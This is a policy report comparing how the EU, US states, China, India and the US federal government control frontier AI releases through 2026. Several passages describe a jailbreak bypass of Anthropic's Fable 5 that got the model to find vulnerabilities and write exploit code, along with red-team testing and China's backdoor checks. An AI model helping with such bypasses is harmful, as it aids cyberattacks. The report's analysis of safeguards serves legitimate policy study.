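The AI Office can also compare reports from different developers and learn things that no single company knows. It might find that one developer accepts a much higher risk of cyber misuse than the others, or that several rely on the same weak safeguard. It can then ask better questions and improve the Code, even if it never withdraws a model.

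But the AI Office does not have to act on a risk it knows about. An official with doubts about a frontier model has no deadline like Frances Kelsey's, because the model may already be on sale. To stop it, the official has to gather evidence, win support within the Commission and be ready to defend the decision in court. Doing nothing is much easier, and if the model later causes harm, the Commission can point out that the developer decided to release it.

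In October Virkkunen argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. In an approval regime, the regulator could refuse permission to a developer that described its model this way, but under the AI Act the remark was only advice.

Much of what the AI Office knows also comes from the companies. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, and wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Checking claims takes skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting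 of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and cited UK AISI's faster hiring and higher pay as an example.

When the AI Office says nothing about a Model Report, customers can't tell whether it has reviewed the report. The EU could make this clearer without requiring approval before release. It could require the AI Office to publish, within 30 days of receiving a report, whether it has reviewed the report and whether it still has serious questions. The model would stay on sale in the meantime.

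### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that also leave the release decision with the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. In the report, they summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

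In California, the public therefore gets information that in Europe may go only to the AI Office. A Model Report can include more detail than a public document, such as how a successful jailbreak works. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
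| Who receives the main report at launch? | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Is there a waiting period? | No | No | No |
| How soon must developers report a serious incident? | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Can a regulator order a withdrawal? | Yes | No comparable power | No comparable power |
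| What is the maximum fine? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York nearly went further with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought the law closer to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

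Under the ban, developers would not have needed anyone's approval to launch. To enforce it, the attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. Developers could fairly object that there was no agreed measure of unreasonable risk. But a developer whose own tests had revealed a serious danger would have had a strong legal reason to wait. Under the law as amended, such a developer must disclose its assessment of the danger but may still launch.

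## China's registration before launch and India's withdrawn permission rule

A company in China must register a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. This is legally a filing, but officials test the service first and can keep it offline until they are satisfied, so it works as an approval system. India announced a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

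### A filing that works as permission

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before serving the public. The final Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, limit this duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). In practice, the phrase covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

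Article 17 of the Measures requires the provider of such a service to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, but doesn't mention a licence. The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in their feeds. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days *after* launch.

The CAC applies almost the same words quite differently to chatbots. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is a generative service for the public, the company then makes a second, much harder "large model" filing. It submits its own safety assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, and creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace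 office can question the model before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the office tests it again.

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the easier first filing. However, the interviewees disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded documents to Beijing, but the law firm Zhong Lun, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, also treats the assessment as a pivotal step in bringing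 a product to market.

Apple went through the process in 2026. In July it received approval to offer its AI features on iPhones, and in November Shanghai's regulator announced a further registration for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Chinese iPhone users were due to get the features in December.

The Measures set no deadline after which a company may launch if the CAC has not answered. The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to accept a complete algorithm filing, but a model that goes through several rounds of testing can take much longer. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. However, a company that never receives a refusal may have no decision to challenge in court. The CAC's published lists show when a service passed but not when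 it applied, so outsiders cannot calculate the usual wait.

### What the model has to pass

Companies can prepare for the filing because China has published pass marks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. The company runs the tests itself or hires an assessor, and its legal representative and responsible managers sign the report.

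| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company runs the first test three times, judging the answers by human review, by keywords and by a classifier. It must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them free of the listed risks.

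The limit on refusals prevents a company from making its chatbot politically safe by having it decline every question about politics. The questions that it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to discuss them without producing prohibited content.

A model that would refuse only 93% of the questions in the bank has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 95% of a random sample of 300. If the company drew five fresh samples and reported the best one, that chance would rise to about 40%. The provincial office's own questioning is a useful check on the reported result, especially if the company doesn't know the questions.

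Eight of the 31 risks come under violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image and promoting separatism, but also terrorism, obscenity and false information. Another nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover harm to individuals' rights, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. TC260 requires at least 50 questions on each core-values and discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. A bank of 2,000 questions, the smallest permitted, therefore includes at least 400 on core values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on the remaining risks, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

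None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability like those that UK AISI and CAISI test for. One sentence in the document's general provisions, with no test questions or pass mark attached, tells providers to be careful with AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

A national standard replaced most of this guidance in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 31 risks and the same pass rates, but moves the size of the question banks and the refusal tests to an appendix "for reference". It adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's phone. Its main requirements omit the sentence about self-copying and weapons.

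In the hypothetical case, the developer's model might pass in China with the bypass still in place, because a question bank can meet every minimum in the standard without including any questions about attacking a bank or a hospital. Provincial officials could still object if they found the weakness, but the published test would do little to help them find it.

### More than a thousand registrations

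China had 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to the regulatory news service MLex. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports a total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026. The CAC therefore accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. A company may register several services built on one model, so these are not counts of models.

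In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a lighter procedure for less risky models. A lighter procedure already exists for applications that use a registered model through its programming interface. Their makers register with the local office, without a national filing, so officials don't have to test the same model again for each application. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had registered this way. The acceleration could also mean that the CAC has more testers or that it checks each service less thoroughly. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because they omit services that are still waiting or whose makers gave up.

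In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had registered, but little can be inferred from this about rejections. Research institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had applied, about 56% of the rest had already registered.

A company that launches without registering can be caught fairly easily. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) describes a duty to display the model's name and registration number prominently, which lets users and app stores spot an unregistered product. Unregistered models were one target of a national campaign against AI misuse in 2025. In Shanghai, platforms had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents by June of that year, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*,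 a review of Chinese AI governance. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first stage of another campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in 2026, though the total covers several kinds of violation.

### Internal use, foreign users and published weights

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or a company's internal use of a model, so a developer can train a frontier model and use it to work on the company's own code without filing anything. Some products sold only to businesses are also exempt, though Bit Wise heard that officials interpret "public" broadly. A company can launch abroad while it waits for an answer in China.

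Published weights are a larger gap. Article 17 regulates services, and publishing a file of weights is not obviously a service. Anyone who builds a public chatbot in China on a downloaded model has to register the chatbot, but a developer could face fewer restrictions on publishing a dangerous model's weights worldwide than on offering a chatbot to the public in China.

China began to address exports of AI technology on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed new controls. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. The commerce ministry justified the controls partly by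 the danger of AI writing malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, which is not among the 31 risks in the domestic test.

The draft is much less strict than it first appears. Companies had to register covered exports immediately, before the final list took effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, allowing companies to export more or less as soon as they report, according to answers reproduced in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new formalities within a week. Foreign customers who use a restricted model over the internet would not need an export licence, because the technology stays in China. The proposed "licence" would therefore work as notification for open weights, while the domestic "filing"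 works as permission.

### India's two-week permission rule

The Indian case also began with a chatbot's remarks about politics. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of Prime Minister Narendra Modi as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and information technology, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules. About a week later, on 1 March, his ministry sent platforms an advisory.

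The Indian IT ministry's advisory told platforms to obtain the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible, keep them from threatening the integrity of elections, and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done. The ministry did not define an unreliable model. Since every large language model sometimes makes things up, a literal reader could conclude that all of them needed permission, including those that millions of Indians were already using. The advisory did not specify what test a model had to pass or when the government had to respond.

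The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and on 2021 rules for intermediaries, companies that carry other people's content. An intermediary that fails to take proper care can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. But neither the Act nor the rules created a licence for AI models, and it was unclear whether a company whose own chatbot writes the answers counts as an intermediary. A ministry can use an advisory to remind companies of existing duties, but it needs a statute, or rules properly made under one, to create a new duty. A developer that launched without permission might therefore have broken no law, though a large platform would have hesitated to do so because the ministry could challenge its legal protection.

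Entrepreneurs and investors objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, who had been building AI tools for Indian farmers, said it had demoralized him. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied that the rule was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, an exemption the advisory did not contain. He also presented permission as a kind of insurance for platforms against consumer lawsuits.

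On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms still had to tell users, for example in a pop-up, that an under-tested model might be unreliable, and to label synthetic images and audio that could pass as real. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary measures and did not revive permission before launch. In February 2026 the government amended the 2021 rules to make labels on synthetic media compulsory.

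### What a government needs before it can require permission

India's rule lacked a legal basis, a test that a model could pass or fail, and staff to run it. China had all three, although its legal basis was weaker than it looks. Article 17 requires only a filing, and a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and that formal law might follow. China's system worked because the CAC already supervised online platforms and could get unregistered products removed, and because companies were unlikely to defeat it in court. In a country where companies routinely sue regulators, courts would probably strike down a permission rule with such a weak legal basis after the first serious refusal.

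A Chinese developer knows that it needs a 95% refusal rate on one set of questions and can measure its model before applying, whereas the United States did not publish the criteria for its own review in 2026. An Indian developer in March 2024 could not have known how to make an "unreliable" model reliable. Officials would also have had no standard to apply, so they could have approved everything or refused whatever seemed politically awkward, and a court would have struggled to say whether either was wrong.

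At China's 2026 pace of 50 national filings a month, if each service took one reviewer ten working days, the reviews would take 6,000 working days a year, or roughly 27 people working full-time. This excludes repeated attempts and the hundreds of applications that local offices register. India's ministry announced its rule without announcing any reviewers. If the rule had stayed in force, officials with other jobs would have had to grant the permissions, and new models would have waited for them.

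These preparations do not transfer easily from one purpose to another. An official can judge a chatbot's answer about Chinese history against a familiar political line within minutes. Testing whether the same model can break into a well-protected network takes specialists, secure computers and sometimes weeks of work. China could use its existing filing system to hold back a model with dangerous cyber skills, which matters for any promise it might make to other states. But it would first need to write a different test and hire different people to run it. It would also have to extend the rule to models that never reach the public, because a developer's staff may be using the most capable models months before the developer files them.

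## The United States in 2026: a voluntary review that came to work as permission

On 2 June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. No statute required American developers to get permission to release a model, but for several weeks Anthropic and OpenAI could not safely launch one without it.

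### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then worked for weeks with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies while the government developed the approach behind the June order.

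Officials disagreed about how far the order should go, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May, according to Duque's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (2026). A leaked draft set the review period at 90 days, and the signed order cut it to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary comparing the two texts, describes this as the only major change. Its author had expected bigger concessions because Trump had declined to sign the draft, saying it was too regulatory.

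### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of hacking skill and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered. Because the benchmark measures only hacking skill, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

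Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask the government whether a model qualified, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would receive the model early.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners, though news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If the partners then had the model for two weeks before the public did, the public launch could come 44 days after the government first received it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days could still claim to be taking part.

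On paper, the order makes the review advisory. It sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a particular model qualifies, and no procedure for cases where testers find a serious danger.

One clause of section 3 became central to the later argument. It states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from treating the review as a source of new powers, but it does not ban licensing, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. Section 5 also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order itself if officials made the voluntary review compulsory.

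Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and expected the courts to block any attempt that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department soon turned to an existing statute that Congress had written to control exports.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

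In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had therefore already taken part in the kind of testing that the order encouraged.

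At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, in any country. The restriction also covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

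Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Although the rule concerned foreigners, American customers also lost access, as did allies that relied on the models for cyber defence.

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. An "is informed" letter instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

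Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick justified the letter by citing the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a regulation about exports to foreign military intelligence and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

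Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the case well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The statute requires interagency and public notice steps, and on 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed them.

A more basic difficulty is that export law may not cover remote use. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export bureau treated remote use of software as outside its jurisdiction. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members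 thought the law did not already cover it.

The government could reply that access eventually transfers the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

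Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's position. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That theory would better support controls on particular dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use. Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out those answers.

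Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. In that case, another developer could receive the same kind of letter before any judge has ruled on whether the department may send one.

### What the bypass showed

Commerce acted after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

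David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic says the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws it found.

Anthropic gave the same material to other models to find out how much the bypass added to an attacker's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

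This is the most useful public evidence in the dispute. If criminals could get the same help from models already on sale, suspending Fable prevented little harm. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the test covered only the flaws in one report, so it cannot show what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further.

More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists also disputed the danger in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who helped organize the letter, discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but not unbeatable, and pointed out that the public had access only to Fable, which Anthropic had trained to refuse offensive work.

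Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, for example if Commerce thought the model too dangerous to release even with strong safeguards. But the government disclosed no specific threat that would let outsiders check its reasoning.

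### Access returns after 18 days

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credited "significant progress" in the talks. The version with fewer safeguards returned before the one Anthropic had designed for the public. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who could use the model, because it could check a list of organizations but not hundreds of millions of customers.

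Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered designated agencies expanded early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside their testers, and significant computing power.

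These promises may affect releases for longer than the classifier does. Anthropic negotiated them in private while its newest models were off the market, and they apply to models it had not yet built. Other developers could not tell whether the government would expect the same from them.

The dispute also led Anthropic to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each jailbreak on four points:

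- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could discover or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon researchers' technique would score very low on the first point. Officials could have disputed that score, but the dispute would at least have been about something measurable.

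### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June. Instead, it gave a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. In an internal memo, he described officials approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI objected that such vetting kept the model from people who defended critical systems, and said it should not become the norm.

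On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The company had waited 12 days.

OpenAI was complying with a request, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers had probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

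To illustrate that calculation with invented numbers, suppose each day of waiting costs a developer one unit of profit and approval takes 12 days. If the developer launches without approval and the government suspends the model, it loses 18 units from 18 days without sales and another 30 because customers lose confidence, a total of 48. It should wait if the probability of suspension is greater than 12/48, or 25%. If approval took 90 days, it would do better to launch even if suspension was certain. The threat of suspension can therefore produce short delays without any legal duty to wait, but it is less effective at producing long ones.

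### The unpublished framework

Officials were still negotiating the framework while OpenAI waited. Stan (2026) reported the talks on 2 July in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Near the end of the month, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary.

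On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met the deadline. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI's early access to American models.

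It is unclear whether the government has used the framework for later models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a month after the framework was finished, and the model's hacking skills make it an obvious candidate. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra crossed it.

The White House publicly turned to a different arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. None of these measures gives a government official a say over a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's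 AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January 2027.

Meanwhile, the government's own testers were struggling. CAISI, now renamed CAISSI to include "superintelligence", had no permanent head by November and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

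### Was the voluntary review really licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. The administration sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. Conner considers these powers together to be a form of licensing that Congress never authorized.

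Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reached a similar conclusion from a different political position. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would lead to involuntary approval. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he judged that his prediction had been correct.

The administration's best defence is that the order makes review voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. Officials also presented the export letter as a response to a specific weakness. A senior White House official called the letter "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and Commerce lifted the controls once it judged that the risk had fallen.

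Kessler weakened this defence in July, because few developers would regard participation as optional after what he told a congressman. The congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's pathway.

The OpenAI case supports the licensing claim better than the Anthropic case does. Officials controlled who could use GPT-5.6 before its general release, and OpenAI waited for their answer. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch, but Commerce acted on evidence about a model already on sale, so the suspension was closer to a recall.

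The claim is therefore strong for late June and early July. After that, it depends mainly on Kessler's warning and the secrecy of the framework. The accord suggests the White House had lost some interest in controlling releases, though it gave up none of its powers. If a developer launched a comparable model without consulting officials and nothing happened, that would be good evidence against the claim.

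Conner also worries about favouritism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. Still, the government sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties but made only a request to OpenAI, perhaps only because OpenAI had not yet launched its model. Without published criteria, it would be hard to tell an unfair decision from a fair one. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee for early access before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

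### Standard, clock, silence, appeal and author

The order, the letter and the request to OpenAI left different gaps in the procedure.

| Question | Executive order of 2 June | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the standard? | A classified threshold for hacking skill; none for release | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test | None published |
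| How long did the clock run? | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | Until further notice; it lasted 18 days | No published limit; it lasted 12 days |
| What did silence mean? | The developer could release | Foreign access stayed barred | No legal bar, but OpenAI waited |
| Could the developer appeal? | The order created no enforceable rights | No public appeal process; a customer sued | No formal decision to appeal against |
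| Who made the decision? | The NSA director on whether a model was covered; the developer on release | The commerce secretary | The administration, without a published decision |

The appeal row shows one disadvantage of keeping permission informal. OpenAI, like a Chinese company still waiting to register its chatbot, had no refusal to challenge in court. A developer in OpenAI's position has less legal protection under a voluntary arrangement than under compulsory licensing like the FDA's.

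In the invented case, the order would leave the developer free to launch on day 30 despite the bypass. Officials might ask it to start with a few approved partners. Or they might say nothing until day 33 and then send an export letter, as happened to Anthropic three days after its launch. The developer could not plan for either, because it would not know what kind of bypass the government considered serious enough to act on.

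### An emergency power with limits

Most of these critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Even on the day it lost both models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Earlier that month, its head, Dario Amodei, had proposed basing such decisions on third-party assessments. By November, a bill for compulsory reviews was before Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

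The Atlantic Council proposes an emergency procedure. CAISI would have to make a written finding before the export bureau could restrict a model. The government could suspend a widely used model only after finding that it was causing broad and continuing harm. Congressional committees would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

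The 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose suspension ended after 18 days. The requirement for a written finding might have helped, because Commerce would have had to identify the harm that Fable was causing. But proof of continuing harm is hard to produce for a model that has been on sale for three days, and attackers might use a serious bypass against hospitals before officials could produce it. A statute could address this by allowing a suspension of a few days on preliminary evidence and requiring the full finding for anything longer.

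De Mooy argues that the government can publish its thresholds without revealing how it tests models. Export rules have long worked this way for encryption and computer hardware, where companies can look up the key length or processor performance that triggers a control. Hacking skill is harder to express as one number, but officials could publish the types of task and the pass mark while keeping only the test questions secret.

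A formal power could make developers less open with government testers. It could also deter other companies from reporting findings like Amazon's, which led to the worldwide suspension of a partner's product. The Atlantic Council recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. The government would then have to find more of the weaknesses itself, which would be difficult on CAISI's budget.

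## US bills that would let the government delay or block a release

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of three proposals that would give the US government a clear legal power over model releases. In June, the government had relied on an export letter and a private request instead. A House bill would make developers wait for a security review before releasing a model. A Senate draft would let officials block a model, and the developer could then challenge the decision in court. A draft by Anthropic would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

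### Up to 60 days with the NSA

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules for the models the bill covers. Before releasing one of these models or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June executive order covers only hacking.

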